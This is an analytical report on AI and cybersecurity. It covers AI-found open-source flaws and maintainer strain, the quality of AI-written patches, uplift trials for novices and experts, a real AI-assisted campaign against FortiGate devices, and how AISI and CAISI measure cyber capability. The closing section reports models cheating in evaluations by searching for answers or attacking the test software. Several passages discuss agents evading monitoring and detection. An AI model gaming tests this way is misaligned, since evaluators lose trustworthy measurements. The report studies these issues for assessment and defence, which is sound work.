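The same shortage of expert time appears on a much larger scale in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there, which had reached 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who to its knowledge had patched 629.

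That left 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. One person would need about 16 working years to check them all at an hour each, or about 126 at eight hours each. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now lets maintainers request scans and sends unchecked reports to those who ask for them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers, and some of these may be false.

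The security company VulnCheck takes a much harsher view of these numbers. In Anthropic's public ledger, it counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

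Some of that criticism goes too far. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, explains that the 217 are only the ledger entries marked "fixed". The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, so that is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that others were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump suggests poor sorting at Anthropic more than slow reporting. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

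Even on the more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The share should rise, since 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were less than two months old. But maintainers showed signs of strain as early as May, when Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. Stenberg had to investigate the 19 before rejecting them. According to KIberblick, curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of an "avalanche" of submissions from all sources.

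Curl's rejection rate is far above the 6% that Anthropic's outside reviewers found, perhaps because maintainers and reviewers judge different things. A reviewer can confirm that a program misbehaves, but the maintainer decides whether anyone could exploit this in normal use and whether the program was ever supposed to prevent it. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainer has decided not to fix it. The reviewers also often lowered the model's severity ratings. As of May, they had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed about 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

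Flaws get fixed much faster when the organisation that finds them also owns the code. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that Microsoft released 1,093 fixes in November, after more than 1,400 in October. A year earlier it averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, puts the year's total at more than 5,160, far more than in any previous year.

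Microsoft can assign paid engineers to the work and doesn't have to persuade a volunteer that a report deserves attention. Anthropic gives the same explanation for the speed of its business customers, who used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. The organisations that run the software then have to test the updates and install them before attackers work out what changed. Microsoft bundles many of its 1,093 fixes together, so each customer has fewer than 1,093 separate jobs, but many customers were already behind on repairs before AI increased the number of patches.

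AI can both find flaws and write patches for them, but a patch that stops the known attack may still be incorrect. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks, at a total cost of about $6,500. Counting every patch that stopped the known attack as correct gave a success rate 1.83 times the true rate, meaning that only about 55% of those patches were correct. Many of the rest changed how the program handled harmless input.

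A smaller study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, supports this. It tested two models on repairing six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models often blocked one way of attacking a flaw and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers concluded that AI repair still needs oversight from skilled engineers who know the code. Six difficult flaws are too few to give a general success rate, and stronger models have come out since. A bad patch that passes its tests is still worse than an unrepaired flaw in one respect, because the owner stops looking for a solution.

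### Could computing budgets replace headcount?

Attackers don't have to repair anything, so none of this settles how much they will depend on experts. In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that they will soon need skilled people much less. He expects states and criminal groups to be limited by the number of tokens they can use, "and not the number of hackers they employ". He says this isn't certain, but thinks it better to prepare and be wrong than to be caught unprepared.

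In his account, an organisation can get results by spending money on tokens when an agent can do two things without human help. It must be able to search for a solution, using a model good enough to make sensible decisions along the way, and it must be able to check that solution quickly and accurately. If both conditions hold, spending more lets the agent try more possibilities, and hiring more experts adds little.

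Writing exploits meets both conditions. An exploit gives its user an ability that the software is supposed to deny, so a computer can check whether it worked. In Heelan's experiments, agents wrote more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter, the kind of program that runs code on web pages. As the tasks got harder, he could still find solutions by spending more, up to the limit of his budget.

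Heelan warned that the interpreters in major browsers are at least ten times as complex, and that nobody could be sure the result would carry over to them until someone tried. Mythos Preview later wrote full exploits for Windows, which has strengthened his case.

Heelan is less confident that agents can do the rest of an attack. An agent can practise an exploit on a private copy of the software any number of times. Once inside somebody else's network, it has to search while the defenders are watching, and one mistake can get it expelled. Heelan thinks this makes it harder to succeed by using more tokens when an attacker is breaking in, moving between machines, staying hidden or removing data. For early signs of change, he suggests watching the related job of keeping a company's live computer systems running, where one wrong action can also be disastrous. If companies start selling agents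 that do that job without people, agents can probably do much of the hacking too.

His conditions fit the evidence from defenders well. Agents do best where a computer can confirm success, as with a crash or a working exploit. They produce more noise where the answer depends on what the owner intended, as in AISI's review of its source code and many of the reports to curl. Repairs can be checked automatically, but not accurately. *PatchBench* found that raising the budget for each task soon stopped improving the results, and that agents increasingly finished without using the full budget. One likely reason is that agents mistake a failed fix for a successful one and stop.

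An attacker can also tolerate mistakes that would ruin a professional's report. Five of the 11 reports from the $18 version of ARTEMIS were useless to the university, but two of the others described critical flaws. For an attacker who needs only one way in, that might be a good return on $182. But unlike Stanford's agents, the attacker would have faced defenders who were free to block the attack.

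The protection those defenders provide depends on their tools. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic. Heelan's prediction will therefore probably come true first in attacks on organisations with weak monitoring, where an agent can make many mistakes without anyone stopping it.

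### Newer comparisons with people

Later cost comparisons seem to favour replacement even more strongly than Stanford's. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent completed a set of capture-the-flag tasks for $109, against $17,218 for people doing the same work. These tasks meet Heelan's conditions by design, since nobody has to judge whether a finding matters. The 156-fold saving is therefore good evidence about tasks of that kind, but not about a whole penetration test.

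*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested agents on a practice network that imitates a company's system for managing user accounts. The best set-ups cost $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding. The researchers estimated, but did not test, that a junior tester at $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours to do the same work, at 10 to 21 times the cost. They warned that the practice network's deliberate weaknesses make agents look better than they would on a real network. They also said that human testers provide judgment, communication and advice on repairs that the tools don't.

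In contests where people did compete, the gap was smaller. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers events run by the training company Hack The Box. In November 2025, teams with and without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. Overall, the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without it, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. Still, the only team to finish all 36 challenges did so without AI, while the best team with AI finished 32.

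*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that the hardest problems also stopped its agent in a live competition in mid-2025. The agent broke into all eight of the easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top difficulty category. This is weak evidence of the present limit, because there were few machines and the models are now well over a year old. But it fits the Hack The Box contest, where AI helped most with speed and the best people still had an advantage on the last few problems.

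By 2026, strong teams were among the keenest to use AI alongside their human experts, though they needed it least. Of the top 25 teams in that year's main Hack The Box contest, 17 had registered AI agents. Across the whole contest, the agents' accounts earned only 4.6% of the points. That figure may understate AI's contribution, since people could also use AI while playing under their own names, but it still makes it unlikely that agents had already replaced the experts.

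## Who gains more from the tools, novices or experts?

Novices gain more than experts when an AI agent can do the whole job, but experts gain more when someone still has to guide the AI. The research looks contradictory partly because some studies gave people chatbots and others used agents. Some studies also count how many people succeed, while others measure how long the successful ones take.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

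The most careful test so far is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American nonprofit research institution. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the AI.

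On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. The gains for whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so they could easily have arisen by chance.

The trial was too small to measure gains of this size well. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, half of them with AI, and 48% of the AI group finished the easiest chain, compared with 30% of the group without it. The estimated gain would be 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 points worse to 39 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, RAND would have needed about 110 novices in each group, more people than in the whole trial.

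The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain gain from another. With groups of the same size, that 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 30 points, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices gained more.

Chatbots probably didn't turn most novices from failures into successes on the easiest chain, since a trial of this size would likely have detected such a large effect. The harder chains give clearer evidence, because nearly everyone failed them even with AI. Any help the chatbots gave was rarely enough for people to finish in the eight hours allowed.

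But people who fail to finish may still get further than they would have without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. A would-be attacker who gets past the discouraging first few hours may keep learning for months, and the trial was too short to measure that.

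Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The models' safeguards slowed some people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The results therefore apply to models with safeguards on.

Trials of this kind have other limits that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals with different motives. They can test only a few routes of attack, and finding no gain on those doesn't rule out a gain on others. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI, which changes quickly. One interviewee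 complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with a model today from how well they would perform after a few years of practice.

### What changed when agents did the work

The models in RAND's trial were already out of date when it published the results in May 2026. Testing newer models with people would have meant recruiting a new group, so RAND ran AI agents on the same challenges instead. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report using Claude Code, a publicly available agent, with two Claude models from the 4.6 generation. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model charges for all of them totaled less than $20.

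Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no expertise can now carry out attacks that defeated technical users in 2025. This is an inference, because RAND's own researchers ran the agents in the follow-up. It had no novices and no comparison group, so it wasn't a second trial.

The inference is still fairly good. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, so a novice could have written them. They intervened only when processes stopped responding, though a novice might have found that harder to deal with, and RAND accepts that some people would find installing the agent daunting. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution, which helps when deciding whether to let an agent continue. A trial that gave Claude Code to new participants like the original 157 would show how much these advantages matter.

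Nobody was trying to detect or stop the attack, either. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which reduced the time and money spent. The agents' times and costs may therefore be a little too low.

If RAND's inference is right, novices would gain more than technical people only on tasks that technical people could already do. On the harder chains, technical participants had failed too, so an agent that works alone would take both groups from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

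Chatbots and agents differ mainly in who carries out the steps. A chatbot suggests a command, and the user has to run it, notice what went wrong and describe the result. An agent repeatedly runs commands itself, reads the output and decides what to do next. Being unable to tell a useful error message from a harmless one therefore seriously limits someone using a chatbot, but matters much less for someone using an agent.

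RAND changed both the models and the way they worked, so its two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from each. A contest at an American university helps separate the two effects. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 new challenges. They gave participants an AI assistant and separately ran agents on the same challenges, using the same three Claude models for both.

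The best agent came second overall, running for about four hours and costing under $100. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the human participants also had, so it beat most teams without a better model, though it could attempt each challenge up to three times. The model also mattered, because the same agent scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 and only 1,100 with the weakest of the three models.

People's conversations with the assistant suggest why they did worse. They typically ran a suggested command and reported back within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. An expert who reviewed some of the conversations thought users were often just passing messages between the AI and the computer, which added delay but seldom any judgment.

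The best participants steered the assistant towards a workable approach by telling it what they suspected and which results looked odd. The weakest teams often kept giving it the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer. That worked only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests overall. Novices in using AI also received 91% of the refusals, often because they had worded a request badly.

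Experience with AI seemed to partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among people who knew little about security but had used AI a lot, 64% earned middling to high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so the first group weren't beginners in the usual sense. The groups were also small.

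A few complete beginners did well. One participant with no background in any of the subjects kept asking the assistant for explanations, solved several challenges and came second among the people with no experience. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed another newcomer to these contests and also found that an agent helped, but that person was already a skilled IT professional. These cases show that AI can help a determined beginner, but not how often it does.

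### Did elite teams gain the most?

Hack The Box drew a different lesson from its November 2025 contest, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The usual reading of the results is the headline of a 2026 SecurityBrief report, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*. The figures in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (March 2026) support that reading for speed but not for the number of challenges solved.

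| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to teams without it | Speed with AI, relative to teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Strong teams could already solve most of what they attempted, so AI had less room to improve their solve rate and mostly saved them time. AI seems to have helped more of the weaker teams solve any challenges. Of the teams that attempted a challenge, 73% of those with AI completed at least one, compared with 46% of those without it.

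According to SecurityBrief, the lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it. The company blames this on poor supervision and agents repeating steps without making progress. That may be right, but it timed only the teams that solved a challenge, which could produce the same pattern even if AI helped. If AI lets a weak team slowly solve a challenge it would otherwise have abandoned, its slow time enters the average, while a similar team without AI gives up and is left out.

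The contest results are also weak evidence about novices and experts, because Hack The Box sorted teams by where they finished, not by earlier experience. A team of beginners with an excellent agent would have counted as elite. The claim that elite teams use AI best is therefore partly circular. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, that comparison included only six AI teams.

Teams also chose whether to enter with AI. Those that connected an agent may have been keener or more skilled than the rest, which would make AI look more useful than it was. Hack The Box also got the 3.2 figure by calculating a ratio for each challenge and averaging the ratios. On a challenge that very few people solved without AI, a handful of extra solutions can produce a very high ratio that raises the average. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27%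 with AI and 16% without, a ratio of only 1.7.

In its report, Hack The Box urges security managers to invest in staff who can direct AI agents. The company sells training for both people and agents, so it would have reason to recommend this whether novices or experts had gained more.

Its results by difficulty are more informative, because they don't depend on sorting the teams. The advantage of having AI was 2.4 times on the easiest challenges, 3.9 times on medium ones and 3.0 times on hard ones. There were three challenges that no team with AI solved. AI apparently helped less on the easiest challenges because more people could solve them without it, and less on the hardest because the agents got stuck too.

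### What low-skilled attackers have done with AI

Unlike contest results, evidence about real attackers comes from what investigators and researchers happen to see. The clearest case of a low-skilled attacker using AI is in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. That is about 15 devices a day, although some belonged to the same organisation.

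The attacker had left plans, tools and notes on a publicly accessible server, so AWS could see how the work was done. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software, producing as much software as one would normally expect from a well-funded team. The break-ins succeeded because owners had left login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second identity check, and none depended on a flaw in the devices themselves.

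AI did much less to improve the attacker's ability to handle difficulties, which AWS rates as low to medium. The attacker got deep into several organisations' networks, but mostly failed when the simplest approach wasn't enough. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a target differed from the plan. When an organisation was well protected, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

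The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, cited the case in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) as an example of AI magnifying attacks. It relied on industry reporting, so its account doesn't independently confirm AWS's. Nobody knows how far the attacker would have got without AI. Guessing weak passwords on a large scale is an old technique. AWS thinks this campaign would once have taken a bigger and more skilled team, but that is an expert judgment, not a measurement.

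Most criminals seem to have gained less. *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), published in May, reports on a study of what people say on underground forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). From a collection of more than 100 million posts, the researchers took nearly 98,000 AI-related discussions dating from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025. They closely read about 3,200 of them.

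AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program, mostly with ordinary programming, and did little for beginners. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to discover a new vulnerability. Safeguards also made a difference, because workarounds became harder to find and usually stopped working within days. AI had more effect on activities that were already largely automated and needed little technical skill, such as running fake social media accounts and filling websites with text to attract advertising.

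Part of the reason is that beginners can already buy ready-made attack tools on the forums, or get them for free, and use them without understanding how they work. They have little reason to use an AI model unless it is better than those tools. RAND's control group, by contrast, just had no AI. The same model may therefore help a novice in a trial but not in practice.

The paper also suggests that most cybercriminals are held back by the need to find victims, collect money and avoid being caught, not by a lack of technical skill. Much of the work is dull administration. In 2026, forum users often announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

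Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, adding months in which agents became much more common. Claude had become a normal programming tool on the forums. Newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from AI, and people used agents mainly for routine administration and running bots. Sophos, which sells security products, reports in *AI in the underground* that more criminals have offered to hire or work with specialists who could run AI for them since January 2026. If anyone could get good results from these tools, criminals would have less reason to pay a specialist.

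The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it is weak evidence about closed groups or governments, and people who have found a profitable method may keep quiet. The researchers reply that forum members usually sell or share what works, and that a real breakthrough would have produced a market in tools and guides. This argument is good for specialised criminal software but weaker for general-purpose agents, because people can buy those directly from the companies that make them. The researchers noticed that when someone asked for an AI-driven bot, others usually suggested an ordinary commercial product.

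### How much the agent leaves for the person

Both patterns make sense if success depends on how many difficult steps the person still has to get right. Suppose an attack has ten such steps, and a novice gets each one right half the time while an expert gets it right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the agent never fails on the steps it takes over. These numbers are invented, but they show how the advantage can move from one group to the other.

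| Steps left for the person | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When the agent takes over the first five steps, the expert gains 17 percentage points and the novice only 3. When it takes over the last two as well, the expert gains another 10 points and the novice another 75. On a long task, partial help therefore benefits the expert more, because the novice still fails at one of the remaining steps. The novice benefits more when the agent does the whole task.

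An easier task has fewer difficult steps, so novices start to benefit sooner. This would explain why RAND's novices seemed to gain from chatbots on the easiest chain but still failed the harder ones, and why the agents then had no trouble with the harder chains. It also fits the experience of the forum users who found that AI wrote code quickly but left faults they couldn't fix.

The table leaves out cases where the agent fails. When a task is too hard for the agent, an expert may see what went wrong and correct it, but a novice is stuck. This probably happened on the hardest Hack The Box challenges. But the range of tasks that are too hard for agents is changing quickly. Nearly everyone using a 2025 chatbot failed RAND's harder chains, and by spring 2026 a public agent could finish them for a few dollars. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the version it first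 tested. A study that finds experts gain most may therefore have tested tasks that agents will soon do alone.

Attackers can also choose easier tasks. A penetration tester must test the systems the client names, including the well-defended ones. The attacker in AWS's case could try thousands of organisations and move on whenever an attack failed. An agent that succeeds against only one target in a hundred is nearly useless to someone who must get into a particular bank, but a novice who doesn't care whom they rob can try more targets. Novices probably gain most from this kind of crime, which is most dangerous to organisations with weak passwords and unpatched flaws.

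A novice who works for a security company can't ignore failures in the same way. The client needs to know which reports are true, and even the best agent on Stanford's network submitted some invalid ones. The novice also has to keep the agent within the agreed limits. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a paper about AI in hacking contests, describes several cases in which participants appeared to use systems they couldn't fully supervise or predict. Such a system might get a contestant disqualified, but it could cause an outage on a client's live network.

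Hack The Box calls the result a "productivity illusion" because junior staff appear to accomplish more but can't check the AI's work. It also warns that if agents take over the routine jobs that juniors learn from, there will be fewer experts later. Its contest lasted three days and couldn't measure what anyone learned, so this worry is plausible but unproven. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study kept asking for explanations, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on whether beginners use AI to learn the work or only to get it done.

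## How do public evaluators measure these abilities, and what do their tests leave out?

Public evaluators mostly measure whether an AI agent can complete an attack on a system that nobody is defending. AISI, which publishes some of the most detailed results, uses a large set of capture-the-flag tasks that each test a particular skill, and a few cyber ranges that test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. The best models now solve nearly all of the hardest timed tasks and finish one of the ranges in more than half of their attempts. These scores are good evidence about attacks on weakly protected networks but much weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected ones. The tests also leave out much of what an agency needs to know when choosing a tool.

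### What a score on a task means

AISI ranks its tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels. A data analyst who knows little about security could usually solve a task at the lowest level. Apprentice tasks need about one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten years, and expert tasks more than ten. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at expert level.

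A model usually gets five attempts at each task, and its score is the average share of attempts that succeed. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

Each task is self-contained and has a known solution, so the 73% score doesn't mean that the model can do 73% of an expert's job. The score also doesn't show how much a second attempt would help. Two attempts would solve about 93% of the tasks if the model had a 73% chance of solving each one on every attempt, but still only 73% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

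Small differences between models' scores mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later expert-level scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, somewhat below the 73% that AISI first published. The later scores would fit 105 attempts per model, such as five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI tested the models that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Mythos Preview.

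### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI built its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. An agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the machines to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

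| Model | Complete attacks in 10 runs | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2, later given as 3 | – |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

The average number of steps can hide wide variation between runs. The first version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged just under 18. AISI also warns that when a model gets stuck, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

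Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least as big as the improvement from three to six successes would occur about 37% of the time.

Results from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, make it more likely that the improvement was real. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure to complete the range revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so anyone relying on a published score should check which one AISI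 tested.

The result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed the simulated network attack in one of ten runs. On a separate test of 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it failed to write any exploits that let an attacker run arbitrary code. The strongest models succeeded on 20 of the 41 tasks, on average. A model can therefore complete an attack on a weakly protected network without being able to write the most serious kind of browser exploit, so a good score on one test is a poor guide to performance on the other.

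### Time horizons

AISI also tries to measure progress on a scale that doesn't depend on a particular test. It estimates how long each of its capture-the-flag tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This refers to how long the tasks would take the expert, and doesn't limit how long the model can work.

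In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the estimated growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, and its results imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

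Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its time, which accounts for some of the difference. AISI doesn't yet know whether the two newer models reflect a faster trend or a one-time jump.

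The estimates also depend on some rough inputs. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Six long tasks are also a small sample. A model that could reliably solve only 70% of all tasks of that length would still have a 12% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Removing any one model from the calculation has less effect. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

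A larger problem is that the tasks are now too easy. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, though it allows 40 times as many on its ranges. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The measure still shows rapid progress, but it understates the newest models' ability.

### Results since August 2026

By 12 August, when AISI and CAISI updated their joint results for Kimi K3, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the main range. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. The best models are so close to full marks that the test will soon stop distinguishing between them.

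CAISI often describes a model's ability by naming an earlier model that performed about as well. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI judged the model similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI combines results from many tests on one scale, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points. The scale makes it easier to compare models that took different tests, but the comparison provides little evidence of what either model could do to a real organisation.

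In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same Chinese company, Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular reached a similar conclusion in October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-step attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

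OpenAI scores its own ranges by whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, which is an easier standard than AISI's average. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 81% chance in 16. A high score from OpenAI and a low one from AISI could therefore describe the same ability. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed may care more about a single success, while a defender who needs dependable results should look at the average.

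### Networks without defenders

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than most real networks of any importance. Nobody watches for intruders or shuts them out, and the ranges lack the defensive software that many companies use. An agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the final goal, which a real network may not have.

The agent also starts inside the network. A real attacker has to get in first, though this may take little skill, since weak passwords gave the attacker in AWS's case access to more than 600 devices. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access, but AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

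Defenders, who are missing from these tests, could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose that each of the 32 steps had a 3% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack. Only about 38% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, so a model that completed 60% of attacks on the undefended range would complete about 23% on the defended one. At 5% per step, it would complete about 12%. The 3% and 5% figures are invented, and an agent told to avoid alerts might trigger far fewer. Current tests can't measure how well an agent avoids detection because they don't penalise it for triggering alerts.

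Evaluators have known about this problem since at least February 2025, when Ghanem said that capture-the-flag tests represent monitoring poorly and that AISI's approach to ranges included defensive tools. But the results AISI and CAISI published in the summer of 2026 came from a range without these tools. AISI is now developing ranges with active monitoring and people or software that respond to an attack as it happens. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND also called for tests with active defenders after their agents solved every challenge in the 2025 trial.

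Some tests do include defences. *AgentCyberRange* had defences on individual machines, and agents got past some of them but left warning signs. Their results also varied a lot between runs. In AISI's exercise on a copy of its own research platform, the more advanced alert system detected the agent, while the basic one didn't. These results suggest that good monitoring would catch many current agents, but neither test included a security team trying to remove the agent.

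### When models cheat

Capture-the-flag tests score a model on whether it submits the right string, which it can sometimes get without solving the task as intended. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for actions that broke the rules or bypassed the intended solution, and found some from all five. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models searched the internet for answers, for instance, or attacked the testing software instead of the target, though nobody had prompted them to cheat. The true rates could be higher, because the AI monitor that looked for violations may have missed some.

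AISI calls this cheating but doesn't imply that the models meant to deceive anyone. The cheating makes close comparisons between models unreliable. GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by only 2.8 percentage points on expert tasks, and it cheated in 11.4% of runs, 3.6 points more than Mythos Preview. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether cheating explains that lead, since some attempts to cheat failed and some of the runs with cheating might have succeeded without it.

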